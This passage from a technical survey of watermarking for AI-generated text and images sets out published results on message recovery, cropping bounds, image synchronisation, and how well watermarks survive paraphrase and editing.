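This works badly on edited text, because one pasted word can outweigh everything else. If the model gave the word a probability of 0.001 and its number happens to be 0.5, the word contributes about −686. Batorski and colleagues therefore assume that each token is foreign with probability $\varepsilon$, which they set to 0.1, and score it by

$$\ln\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{p}\,u^{1/p-1} + \varepsilon\right].$$

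No token can now subtract more than $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

The model-aware decoder still needs more than $\log N/h$ tokens on unedited text, because it uses only the number of the written token and not those of the tokens that weren't chosen. Without the allowance for foreign tokens, a token of probability $p$ contributes $\ln(1/p) - (1-p)$ nats on average, compared with $\ln(1/p)$ for the exact decoder. The loss is always below 1 nat per token. It matters little when the model has many good choices, but on the biased coin it leaves only 0.145 of the 0.325 nats per flip. Naming one of $2^{32}$ users would then take about 153 flips, more than the 112 that the collision rate gives.

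### What CertMark recovers after edits

Batorski and colleagues tested 16-bit messages in text completions of 150 to 300 tokens. In a copy-paste attack, which replaces part of each text with stretches of unmarked text, CertMark performed best overall on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. A pasted stretch disrupts the watermark only at its own tokens and the next three positions.

Scattered edits do more damage, because each one disturbs about four scored positions. On Qwen3.5-4B, CertMark with a single 16-bit chunk recovered between 96.5% and 99.7% of the bits after random replacement or deletion of 10% of the tokens. At that rate it beat MPAC and XMark, two schemes that bias the model's probabilities. At 20% it fell behind CycleShift, a more strongly biased scheme. At 30%, about a quarter of the positions survive, and CertMark recovered 57% to 74% of the bits, compared with 50% for guessing.

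These percentages are higher than the share of messages recovered in full. A decoder that picks one 16-bit value returns either the correct message or an essentially random one, which has about half its bits right. A bit accuracy of 57% to 74% therefore means it recovered the full message in only about 14% to 48% of cases.

Dividing the message into 2-bit chunks raised accuracy at 30% to between 69% and 77%, since each chunk needs less evidence. Access to the model did not help against these edits, because the main damage is lost contexts. CycleShift's advantage came with lower text quality, as its completions had an average perplexity of 7.5 under a larger model, compared with 5.3 for CertMark.

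A scheme that recovers messages well from unedited content may recover them poorly after edits. MirrorMark, another distortion-free scheme, recovered every message from unedited completions, but only 53% to 59% of the bits after 30% edits. *TRACEMARK* (2026) argues similarly that reading a message from an unedited image does not show that its source can be identified after editing.

### How often CertMark abstains

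The certificate is most useful when evidence is scarce, but in those cases the decoder mostly returns nothing. Batorski and colleagues applied the certificate to unedited texts of 150 tokens at $\delta = 0.0001$. The table gives the share of message chunks for which the decoder returned nothing.

| Task | Text only, Qwen3.5-4B | Text only, Llama-3.1-8B | With the model, Qwen3.5-4B | With the model, Llama-3.1-8B |
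|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 17.8% | 38.4% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Stories | 16.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Summaries | 90.2% | 100% | 60.4% | 85.6% |

A summary leaves the model little choice of words. On Llama-3.1-8B, 88% of the words in CertMark's summaries were the ones the model ranked most likely, compared with 68% in its completions. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because He and colleagues prove a minimum miss rate that rises as the model's output becomes more predictable. But on Llama's stories, giving the decoder access to the model cut abstention from 98% to 6%, so the text-only decoder was failing to use evidence in those texts.

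At this level, neither decoder returned a wrong message for any of the 950 chunks from each model. On unmarked text at $\delta = 0.001$, the text-only decoder returned a message for 6 of 950 chunks from Qwen3.5-4B and 1 of 950 from Llama-3.1-8B, where about 1 was expected. The excess for Qwen may come from using a single key, because a common phrase that scores high by chance under that key does so in every text that contains it, whereas the theorem averages over keys.

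Batorski and colleagues made their measurements on edited text without letting the decoder abstain, so the results do not show how often the certified decoder would still answer after edits. The bound on wrong answers still holds after editing, because wrong values still give uniformly random numbers. No corresponding theorem gives the number of tokens needed for recovery after a given share of edits. The score for foreign tokens also treats edits at different positions as independent, but real editors change whole phrases, and even one isolated replacement spoils four neighbouring positions.

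### Users who prompt repeatedly or work together

CertMark's certificate assumes that the text contains only one message. If someone combines passages from two accounts, both messages leave evidence in the text, and the second message no longer scores at chance level.

Cohen and colleagues designed their scheme for cases like three people writing a legal brief together, each borrowing from their own ChatGPT responses and making changes. The scheme should identify at least one of them and nobody else. They also allow each user to prompt adaptively, choosing each request after seeing earlier responses, and then to combine pieces of many responses.

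Their guarantee counts blocks, which are stretches of output with enough entropy to carry a mark. A single surviving block is enough for detection. Tracing one of $n$ users when up to $c$ of them collude requires on the order of

$$c^2 \log^2 c \cdot \log n \cdot \lambda$$

blocks, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter. Ten colluders require about 280 times as many blocks as two, before constants, which are also very large.

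Even without collusion, the scheme needs far more text than the minimum. It assigns each block to one randomly chosen digit of the user's number, so a tracer has to collect blocks until every digit has appeared. For 30 digits and a failure probability of one in a thousand, Cohen and colleagues' bound is $30(\ln 30 + \ln 1000)$, or about 309 blocks. Each block needs at least 6.9 nats to keep false positives below one in a thousand, so the total is over 2,100 nats, or about 560 tokens at GPT-2's entropy rate.

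How much editing a block tolerates depends on the underlying detection scheme. The guarantee carries over from any scheme that is undetectable and stays robust when users prompt adaptively. Cohen and colleagues prove this robustness only for the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which requires the text to contain blocks copied word for word. The proved guarantee therefore does not cover text in which an editor has changed one word in every block.

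Cohen and colleagues conjecture that the edit-tolerant codes of Christ and Gunn and of Golowich and Moitra also withstand adaptive prompting. If that holds for Golowich and Moitra's code, the construction would give a message-carrying watermark that provably survives deletions without extra assumptions about the model's output. A proof would have to be specific to the code, because Cohen and colleagues show that robustness for a single prompt does not in general imply robustness for a series of them. They withdrew an earlier claim that it did for certain schemes.

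## What does it cost to survive cropping?

A piece cropped from a watermarked text or image may contain none of the watermark. Li and colleagues prove how widely a scheme must spread its watermark for a detector to find it in every excerpt of a given length.

### How many positions must carry the mark

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens and the detector must work on any $w$ consecutive tokens. If some stretch of $w$ tokens contained no marked position, it would be exactly what the model would have written without the watermark. A detector that saw only that stretch could do no better than guess. Every stretch must therefore contain at least one marked position. The text has $n-w+1$ stretches, and each position lies in at most $w$ of them, so a footprint of $m$ marked positions has to satisfy

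$$m\,w \ge n-w+1.$$

In other words, the footprint times the excerpt length must be at least of order $n$.

For a 1,000-token text and 50-token excerpts, the bound is 951/50, so the scheme needs at least 20 marked positions, and marking every fiftieth token is enough. Excerpts of 10 tokens need 100 marked positions. If the excerpt length stays fixed, the number of marked positions must grow in proportion to the length of the text. The scheme that identifies a billion users by two odd words at the start therefore fails, because a quotation from the middle contains neither word.

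These are the minimum numbers for the mark to be present, and detecting it takes more. A GPT-2 token carries about 3.8 nats on average under a distortion-free scheme. A false-positive rate of one in a million requires 13.8 nats, or about four tokens, so each 50-token excerpt would need four marked tokens and the whole text would need 80.

A message that must survive cropping also has to be shorter, because all of it must fit into the shortest excerpt. At 1.4 nats per token, a 1,000-token text can carry about 2,000 bits, but a message that must survive in every 50-token excerpt can be only about 100 bits long.

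### Saying where the excerpt came from

A detector may also have to say which part of the original an excerpt came from. Li and colleagues treat this as attribution with blocks of text in place of users. They divide the text into $n/w$ blocks and give the detector one of them at random. Identifying the block takes $\ln(n/w)$ nats, and a block of $w$ tokens with a distortion budget of $\Delta$ carries at most $w\Delta$, so up to lower-order terms

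$$w\Delta \ge \ln(n/w).$$

The example has 20 blocks and $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, so $\Delta$ must be at least about 0.06 nats per token for a 50-token excerpt. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, Fano's inequality implies that any method identifies the wrong block at least 43% of the time. Halving $\Delta$ from 0.06 to 0.03 increases the shortest usable excerpt from 50 tokens to about 83.

### What the theorem assumes

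The footprint bound applies to marks that are local edits, which change the content only at or near the marked positions. If each edit also disturbs $r$ neighbours on either side, the theorem divides the bound by $2r+1$. The resulting bound is loose. With $r=2$, it requires only 4 marked positions in the example, although touching every 50-token excerpt takes 18.

Post-hoc image and audio watermarks fit this assumption, but text often does not, because changing one word can change everything the model writes afterwards. In an extreme example from Li and colleagues, all of a source's symbols are perfectly correlated, so setting one symbol determines the rest and every excerpt shows the mark. A green list marks every token, so the assumption holds trivially and the theorem adds nothing.

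The condition for identifying the block also assumes that the blocks are independent. In correlated content, a cropped block can differ from ordinary text by more than the budget used inside it, so the proof fails. Li and colleagues searched numerically for a correlated source that breaks the inequality and found none, but they have not proved that the inequality holds for correlated sources in general.

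### One reading for the whole or one for each region

A global readout computes one statistic from all of the content, such as the number of green tokens in a document. A regional readout computes a separate result for each part. For example, the audio watermark AudioSeal scores every sample of a recording.

A scheme's footprint and readout are separate design choices. Li and colleagues classified 20 published schemes and found that almost all of them mark the whole text, image or recording, including many with only a global readout. Gaussian Shading, for example, writes its message across all of an image's initial noise and reads it as a whole. The schemes that can locate a mark, including the image schemes SEAL and EditGuard, all spread it everywhere and read it region by region. No scheme has a small footprint and also locates the mark finely, and the theorem shows that none can for local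 edits.

A text detector can use the window search described earlier to calculate its statistic for individual regions instead of the whole text, because an excerpt still contains the neighbouring words needed to compute the hash. Most image watermarks have no equivalent.

Tree-Ring is the only scheme in the classification with a small footprint, but the footprint is small only in the frequency spectrum of the initial noise. The mark affects the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. The detector still fails on crops, for a reason the theorem does not cover.

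### Why images lose their alignment

Software often enlarges a cropped picture to fill a standard frame, and many detectors resize their input to a fixed resolution anyway. The detector then has no record of where each remaining pixel was originally or how much the picture was enlarged.

The detector could try many combinations of shift and scale, but trying 1,000 of them requires about $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats of extra evidence to keep the same false-positive rate. Rotation and perspective changes multiply the combinations until a full search becomes impractical.

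Misalignment is especially harmful to initial-noise marks because their detectors compare the recovered noise with the expected pattern position by position. Neighbouring noise values are independent, so a value shifted by even one position matches the pattern no better than a random value would.

*Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček et al., 2025) tested Tree-Ring on 1,000 generated images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Tree-Ring detected every unaltered image, 90% of mirrored images, 1% of images cropped to half, which is no better than chance, and none of those rotated by 30 degrees.

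Some earlier work made cropping look easier to survive than it is. Fernandez and colleagues point out that two post-hoc schemes, MBRS and CIN, were trained on "fake" crops, which kept the remaining pixels in their original positions on a black background. After real cropping, both schemes read 50% of the message bits correctly, the same as guessing.

Published results for the same scheme can therefore differ widely. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (ICCV 2025) reports an AUC of 0.91 for Tree-Ring after centre cropping. If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked images follow bell curves of equal width, Tree-Ring would detect about a third of watermarked images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Fernandez and colleagues found that it detected only 1%. The two tests used different images, but the size of the gap suggests that the crops also differed in difficulty.

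### Crop-and-resize on a pseudorandom-code watermark

Francati and colleagues studied how cropping affects an image watermark by Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, which uses a pseudorandom code. They ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator that starts from 16,384 random numbers. The scheme sets the sign of each number to match one bit of a codeword.

Running the generation process backwards is imprecise, so about 10% of the signs come out wrong even for an unedited image. Noise, blur and colour adjustments raised this to at most 26%, and the decoder corrected all but 1%. Heavy JPEG compression flipped 32% of the signs, and 10% were still wrong after decoding, but the detector found the watermark.

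Cropping a narrow border and resizing the picture to its original dimensions barely changed its appearance but flipped close to half of the signs in more than 1,000 tests. In one example, 48.07% of the signs were wrong before decoding and 48.96% afterwards. The decoder did not recover the codeword in any trial, and detection also failed.

Comparison tests by Francati and colleagues suggest that the damage comes more from lost alignment than from resampling (recalculating every pixel on a new grid), although they attribute it to resampling. Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again resamples every pixel, but flipped only about 12% of the signs. Cropping and filling the border with black, which leaves the remaining pixels in place, flipped about 17%. Shrinking the picture inside a black frame, which changes both position and scale, flipped about half.

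The 48.07% error in the example is close to the 50% ceiling for binary marks, but someone who knew that image's codeword could still recognise it. When 16,384 random bits are compared with an unrelated string, the share that disagrees has a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points, so the error is about five standard deviations below chance.

But as with text, the codeword is fresh each time and the detector has only the parity checks. At this error rate, a check on three positions holds 50.003% of the time, so distinguishing that from chance by four standard deviations would take about 5 billion checks. In this example, one drawback of making the mark undetectable is that it cannot be read after a small crop.

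### Keeping the mark away from the edges

One remedy is to write the mark only into the central part of the initial noise, where a crop is less likely to remove it. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* calls this centre-aware embedding and combines it with a correction to Tree-Ring's ring pattern. The noise must be real-valued, so its frequency spectrum must be symmetric, and Tree-Ring's pattern breaks that symmetry.

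In a test where a decoder had to pick the right pattern from about 2,000 candidates, Tree-Ring succeeded 2.1% of the time after cropping. Correcting the symmetry raised this to 37.4%, and adding centre-aware embedding raised it to 100%. Accuracy after changes such as blur and compression fell slightly, from 85.6% to 83.8%, while accuracy after regeneration rose from 81.2% to 87.8%.

A watermark in the middle of an image can't survive every crop, because a piece cut from a corner may miss it. At the smallest crop size in the tests, the improved ring scheme identified 81.8% of images after centre cropping and 48.9% after random cropping. A variant with a square binary pattern identified 55.5% after centre cropping and 95.5% after random cropping. The two kinds of crop were evidently not equally severe, so these figures don't isolate the effect of position.

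### Repeating the message everywhere

Watermark Anything follows the footprint theorem more directly by putting the whole message in every region. For each pixel, its extractor predicts whether the mark is present and what the 32 message bits are. Fernandez and colleagues found that it read 99% of the bits correctly from images cropped to half, without realigning them. The repeated message is still vulnerable to other geometric changes. The extractor read 50% of the bits correctly after a 30-degree rotation and 68% after a strong change of perspective.

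Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Local Watermarks*, measured how much marked area a detector needs. They confined the marks of five schemes to one region of each picture, averaging 9% to 15% of its area, and tested 800 photographs under 55 transformations. Even without any transformation, Watermark Anything read only 70.2% of the bits from these small regions. MaskWM, which carries a 64-bit message, read 97.3% but altered the pictures more, with a PSNR of 49.5 dB compared with 62.5 dB for Watermark Anything.

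The five schemes carry messages of different lengths, so Yao and colleagues also calculated the probability that random guessing would match as many bits. Their evidence score rises by 1 for each tenfold drop in that probability, so a score of 3 means one in a thousand. On one set of photographs, MaskWM averaged 3.8 across all transformations when the marked region covered less than 3% of the picture and 9.7 when it covered more than 40%. The score for PixelSeal, which normally spreads a 256-bit message over the whole picture, rose from 0.4 to 27.4. The marked area that remains limits an image watermark much as excerpt length limits a text watermark.

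### Restoring the alignment

A detector can work out what geometric change an image has undergone and undo it, so the mark doesn't have to tolerate every such change. This is called synchronisation. *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* (2023) describes two older approaches. One added a known template to the image and used it to estimate the change. The other wrote the message into a mathematical representation that stays the same when the image is shifted, rotated or resized. Both usually handled only particular distortions.

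*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) applies the template idea to models that produce a picture as a sequence of tokens. Its pattern puts a different short message in each quarter of the picture. The detector finds the boundaries between the quarters and uses them to work out how the image was flipped, rotated or cropped. According to Fernandez and colleagues, the method handles rotations only up to 20 degrees and crops only if they keep the top-left corner.

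SyncSeal, by Fernandez and colleagues, learns its signal instead. One network adds a faint pattern to the whole picture, and another predicts where the four corners of the altered picture were in the original. If someone keeps only the lower-right quarter, for instance, the new top-left corner was at the centre of the original. The four corners have eight coordinates in total, exactly enough to determine any combination of cropping, rotation, flipping and change of perspective. The software then reverses the change and passes the picture to the ordinary watermark detector.

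During training, each picture goes through three random geometric changes and two changes to its pixel values, such as compression or blur. The networks learn to minimise the distance between the predicted and true corners. A third network learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, which pushes the training towards an invisible pattern.

Fernandez and colleagues added SyncSeal to existing schemes and repeated their tests. The table gives the share of message bits read correctly for the first four schemes and the share of images detected at a 1% false-positive rate for Tree-Ring.

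| Scheme | Half crop, alone | Half crop, with SyncSeal | 30° rotation, alone | 30° rotation, with SyncSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 50% | 83% | 49% | 100% |
| MBRS | 50% | 57% | 50% | 88% |
| TrustMark | 53% | 92% | 50% | 99% |
| Watermark Anything | 99% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| Tree-Ring | 1% | 72% | 0% | 94% |

Synchronisation improves robustness to cropping less than to rotation because it can realign the remaining content but cannot restore what the crop removed. Its predicted corners were also off by about 7 pixels on average for half crops of 512-pixel images, and one noise position in Stable Diffusion is 8 pixels wide. A scheme that compares signs position by position, like the pseudorandom-code watermark, might therefore remain partly misaligned. Fernandez and colleagues did not test that scheme.

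Errors in the two stages can also compound. Watermark Anything did slightly worse on crops with SyncSeal than without it, and adding SyncSeal lowered MBRS from 98% to 95% on unaltered images. SyncSeal cannot determine the original resolution of a resized image, which matters for Tree-Ring when different generators produce images of different sizes.

The synchronisation signal must also survive cropping, so it has to cover the whole picture, which lowers image quality. Yao and colleagues found that adding SyncSeal lowered the PSNR by 7 dB for MaskWM and by 19 dB for Watermark Anything, although every scheme stayed above 42 dB. The drops are so large partly because those two schemes watermarked only a small region, while SyncSeal altered the whole picture.

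In exchange, MaskWM's average evidence score under geometric changes rose from 5.1 to 10.9. The score stayed below 0.5 when Yao and colleagues flipped a picture upside down or placed it in a larger canvas that a generative model filled in. MaskWM still located the marked region in the flipped pictures almost as well as in unaltered ones, but it read the message no better than by guessing.

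## Can a watermark survive paraphrase?

A rewriter with enough skill and time can remove any text watermark, but some watermarks survive the paraphrasing programs that researchers have tried. Guarantees of robustness to edits do not cover every paraphrase, because they hold only when an editor changes a limited number of tokens, and a paraphrase can change nearly all of them.

The sentence "The committee postponed the vote until March because two members were ill" could be paraphrased as "With two of its members sick, the panel put off voting till March." Turning one into the other takes 13 single-word edits. Turning the original into a 13-word sentence on a different subject would also take at most 13, so we can't use edit distance to distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an unrelated sentence.

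Edit distance can also understate a change in meaning. Adding "not" is a single edit, but it reverses a sentence's meaning, and a watermark that tolerates edits will still attribute the altered sentence to the model. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* puts two marks in every token to detect such changes. One depends on a single preceding token and survives most edits, while the other depends on all the preceding text and breaks easily. If the detector finds only the first mark, it reports tampering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method's tampering detection rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-mark scheme.

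### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly making the content worse. A weak watermark resists only a stated class of changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

- The rewriter can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a new response to the prompt is at least as good as the original.
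- The rewriter can find small changes that preserve quality. Each attempted change must have some fixed chance of succeeding, and a reasonable number of successful changes must lead to a response that no longer depends on the starting one.

Under these assumptions, the rewriter can turn a marked response into one that is at least as good and that the detector almost certainly doesn't flag. This is true of every scheme for text or images, even if the key is secret and the detector knows the prompt.

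As with the ceiling on edits, the proof relies on the detector's low false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, a rewriter who arrives at a good response unrelated to the key escapes detection 99% of the time. The provider can't fix this by flagging more good responses, because the detector would then flag more text written by people.

The theorem allows the rewriter to change the meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade, and that essay could make different points. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a watermark could survive every rewrite that preserves meaning.

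Some prompts have only one good response, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. Any change to such a response makes it worse, but a scheme can't watermark it either. Zhang and colleagues argue that their assumptions are reasonable wherever watermarking is possible. They also expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer should be able to recognise one.

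They tested the idea on text from Llama-2-7B. The average $z$-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the key sequence. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original texts, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those averages cover only the texts from which the watermark was successfully removed. The green list's final average $z$-score was only just below 1.645, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%.

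### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To see whether a text loses its connection to the original, they applied up to 1,000 small changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document, and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases needed a stronger model. So the rewritten texts were still far from independent of their starting points.

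A text that is fully independent of the original loses its watermark, but a text can also lose it while keeping the original's subject and structure. In the same experiments, 26.1% of the rewritten texts escaped detection on average, though all of them remained traceable.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption about quality by comparing automatic judges with 795 human judgments they collected of rewritten texts. The best judge scored 77.4 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Such errors add up when a rewriter relies on the judge hundreds of times. Human reviewers found that 59.5% of the texts that had escaped detection were worse than the originals, which left an average success rate of 10.5%.

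That average covers 21 combinations of watermark and type of change, and a determined rewriter would choose the most effective type of change. After human review, the most effective type for each watermark succeeded 22.7% of the time against a green list and 18.1% against the Adaptive scheme, which adds a mark only where the model has a real choice of words. The figure was 48.6% against SIR, which bases its green list on the meaning of the preceding text. Ten volunteers did the review, reading at most 20 texts per combination. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make removal easier.

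They also doubt that small changes can always lead from one good response to another. Turning the plot of *Star Wars* into that of *The Lord of the Rings* would probably require passing through muddled mixtures of the two. If the rewriter rejects every text worse than the original, it may never reach some good responses.

The theorem has little practical value when the rewriter is as capable as the watermarked model because, as Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, such a rewriter could ignore the marked text and write a new response. Removing a watermark is only worthwhile if the marked model is better than the available unmarked tools, or if rewriting takes less work than starting again. The practical question is therefore how well a mark survives rewriters who are less capable than the model and have limited time.

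### How different do marked and unmarked texts have to be?

Before the theorem, researchers had debated a more general limit on detection, based on total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. The share of machine text in that set can exceed the share of human text by at most TV, so the detection rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV. Plotting this limit for all false-positive rates and taking the area under the line gives the bound of Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

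$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUC of at most 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detects at most 21% of machine text. Detecting 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV should shrink as models improve, because better models write more like people. They estimated that it fell as GPT-2 models grew larger, though they had to reduce the vocabulary to five groups of tokens to make the estimate. This argument is about detecting unmarked text. As they note, a watermark can raise TV because the detector has the key as well as the text. Marked text, unlike human text, depends on the key, so the two can be easy to separate even if they read exactly alike. Rewriting the text without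 knowing the key can lower this TV but can't raise it.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%. For a single flip, TV is 0.2. For 100 flips of the same coin it is about 0.96, and the bound on the AUC rises to 0.999. In general, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. If TV for one sample is $\delta$, the number of samples needed for an AUC of $A$ is on the order of

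$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-A}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $A = 0.95$, this is about 75, ignoring constants.

The reply helps an investigator who has hundreds of posts from one social media account, but not a teacher with a single short essay. It also fails if the rewriting removes all trace of the key, because then TV is 0 for each sample and stays 0 however many samples the detector collects.

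### If the rewriter has to keep the meaning

A more favourable limit applies to rewriters who must preserve meaning. Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, sort all possible texts into $K$ groups with the same meaning and let the rewriter replace a text with any other in its group. The smallest possible miss rate for a distortion-free mark is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(P(k) - \alpha\right)_+,$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability that the model writes a text from group $k$, $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate, and negative terms count as zero. It has the same form as the formula of He and colleagues for unedited text, with groups of texts in place of single texts. The false-positive rate is stricter here, since a human text counts as wrongly flagged if the detector would flag any rewording of it.

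Suppose the model has 50 equally likely meanings to choose from and $\alpha$ is 1%. Each group contributes 2% minus 1%, and the 50 groups add up to 50%, so every scheme misses at least half of marked texts. With 100 or more equally likely meanings, this minimum miss rate falls to zero. Only the model's choice of meaning can carry a mark that survives every paraphrase, so a model has far less room to mark a summary or a translation than a story.

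This doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because the rewriter in that theorem may change the meaning. But it depends on meanings falling into separate groups. In real language, meanings vary gradually, and a small change can move a sentence across any boundary a scheme draws.

### Marking sentences by their meaning

*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is one of the earliest watermarks to draw such boundaries. It marks whole sentences instead of tokens, using an encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. The embedding acts as a position in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Hou and colleagues trained the encoder further on pairs of paraphrases to bring their embeddings closer.

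The scheme first cuts the space into eight regions with three secret random planes through the origin. Each sentence gets a three-digit code that records which side of each plane it is on. This is called locality-sensitive hashing because nearby points usually get the same code.

The model then writes one sentence at a time. The region of the previous sentence and a secret number determine which two of the eight regions are allowed next. The program has the model generate a candidate sentence, computes its embedding and accepts it if it lands in an allowed region. It also rejects candidates too close to a plane, since a slight rewording could move them across it. If a candidate fails, the model generates another, up to a fixed limit. A random sentence lands in an allowed region a quarter of the time, so this takes about four attempts per sentence, plus more to replace candidates rejected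 for being near a plane.

The detector splits the text into sentences, recomputes the regions and counts how many sentences, $H$, lie in allowed ones. For $n$ sentences it uses the same kind of score as a green list:

$$z = \frac{H - n/4}{\sqrt{3n/16}}.$$

If all ten sentences of a text are in allowed regions, $z$ is 5.5, which would happen by chance in about one in a million unmarked texts. Six or more sentences would be in allowed regions in about 2% of unmarked texts and seven or more in about 0.4%, so keeping the false-positive rate below 1% requires a threshold of seven sentences.

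Marking sentences instead of tokens makes a watermark more durable but provides less evidence. Each sentence provides at most $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats, so ten provide at most 13.9. The GPT-2 green list described earlier provides 0.305 nats per token, or 61 nats over 200 tokens. The sentence mark is better only if paraphrase destroys much more of the token mark than of the sentence mark.

The damage from paraphrase depends on how often rewording moves a sentence into a different region, as in Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay's law for sentence-level marks. If one sentence in five moves, a sentence and its predecessor both keep their regions 64% of the time. Counting chance matches, about seven in ten sentences still land in allowed regions, which is right at the threshold.

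Hou and colleagues tested 200-token texts from a small model at a false-positive rate of 1%. On news text, SemStamp detected 93.9% of unaltered texts, compared with 98.4% for a green-list watermark. After a chatbot model paraphrased the texts, SemStamp detected 33.9% and the green list 17.4%. The gap after paraphrase was wider on book summaries, where SemStamp detected 55.0% and the green list 17.2%.

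*k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the random planes with clusters fitted to sentences from a particular kind of text, such as news. Fewer sentences then lie near a boundary, which makes the mark more robust to paraphrase and reduces the number of sampling attempts. But the mark is less robust when the encoder's training text and the marked text come from different domains.

### What happens when sentences split, merge or move?

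Tests of sentence-level schemes have usually paraphrased one sentence at a time, which preserves the number and order of sentences. A person rewriting an essay would change both. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) analyses how these changes affect SemStamp and similar schemes.

Moving a sentence gives it a new predecessor. The sentence stays in the same region, but the detector now derives the allowed regions from the new predecessor, so the sentence passes only by chance. If reordering gives every sentence a predecessor from a different region than its original predecessor's, the expected $z$-score falls to about zero, even though no words have changed.

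Splitting a sentence in two disrupts three of the detector's checks. Either half may fall outside the original sentence's region, and the second half now determines which regions are allowed for the next sentence. Merging two sentences disrupts two checks and leaves fewer sentences to count. These changes affect token-level watermarks much less, since moving an intact sentence changes the context of only a few tokens near its boundaries.

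Diaa and colleagues tested six schemes on English news text of up to about 256 tokens, generated by Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a removal as successful only if the detector missed the rewritten text and a judging model scored it at least 90% for preserving the content. The table shows the strongest result for each type of rewriting at a false-positive rate of 5%. The last type is designed to defeat the scheme being tested.

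| Scheme | Unaltered texts detected | Removed by paraphrasing each sentence | Removed by paraphrasing the whole text | Removed by rewriting aimed at the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 93.1% | 11.9% | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| k-SemStamp | 97.1% | 5.2% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| PMark | 97.2% | 2.8% | 26.9% | 46.1% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 15.6% | 18.7% | 32.6% |
| SwordStamp | 94.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 18.7% |
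| k-SwordStamp | 97.0% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

Testing a watermark only against sentence-by-sentence paraphrase can overstate its robustness. PMark, a distortion-free scheme, performed best of the six on that test, but rewriting aimed at PMark removed its mark about 16 times as often.

The removal rates include texts that the detector would have missed anyway. This matters most for SAMark, whose detector has to infer part of the secret from the text. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected only 45.7% of unaltered texts, so its 61.3% removal rate is due more to weak detection than to effective rewriting.

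### Less dependence on sentence structure

SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp are Diaa and colleagues' modifications of SemStamp and k-SemStamp. They make three main changes.

The program generates 64 candidates and picks the one deepest inside an allowed region, instead of accepting the first that falls in one. A rewording then has to shift the meaning further to cross a boundary. For k-SemStamp, this change alone lowered the success rate of the strongest rewriting attack from 33.3% to 20.0%.

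The allowed regions also stay the same throughout the text, so sentence order no longer affects the score. This lowered the rate further, to 12.1%. But the model then repeated itself, because consecutive sentences could share a region. Preferring candidates from a different region than the previous sentence reduced the repetition and raised the success rate to 22.6%.

Finally, the program marks pieces of sentences instead of whole ones. It cuts any sentence longer than 15 words where the encoder finds the largest change in meaning, then cuts the parts again if they are still too long. The detector applies the same rule, so it often splits merged sentences near their original boundary. Shorter pieces also give the detector more to count. This change brought the success rate down to 10.8%.

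Anyone who collects enough marked text can work out which of the eight regions the key favours, as with Unigram's fixed green list. Diaa and colleagues reply that varying the regions would add little protection, because an observer would only have to learn an 8-by-8 table instead of a list of eight. An observer who knows the regions would still have to write a faithful paraphrase that avoids them.

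An unmarked text on a single topic can also score highly, because its sentences cluster in a few regions and the key sometimes happens to favour those regions. Diaa and colleagues therefore had to set the $z$ threshold for k-SwordStamp at 2.40 to get a false-positive rate of 5%, whereas the usual formula gives 1.64.

The scheme also needs more computation, generating 107 candidates per sentence compared with 4.9 for k-SemStamp. A judging model's quality score for the marked text fell from 80.6% to 76.2%.

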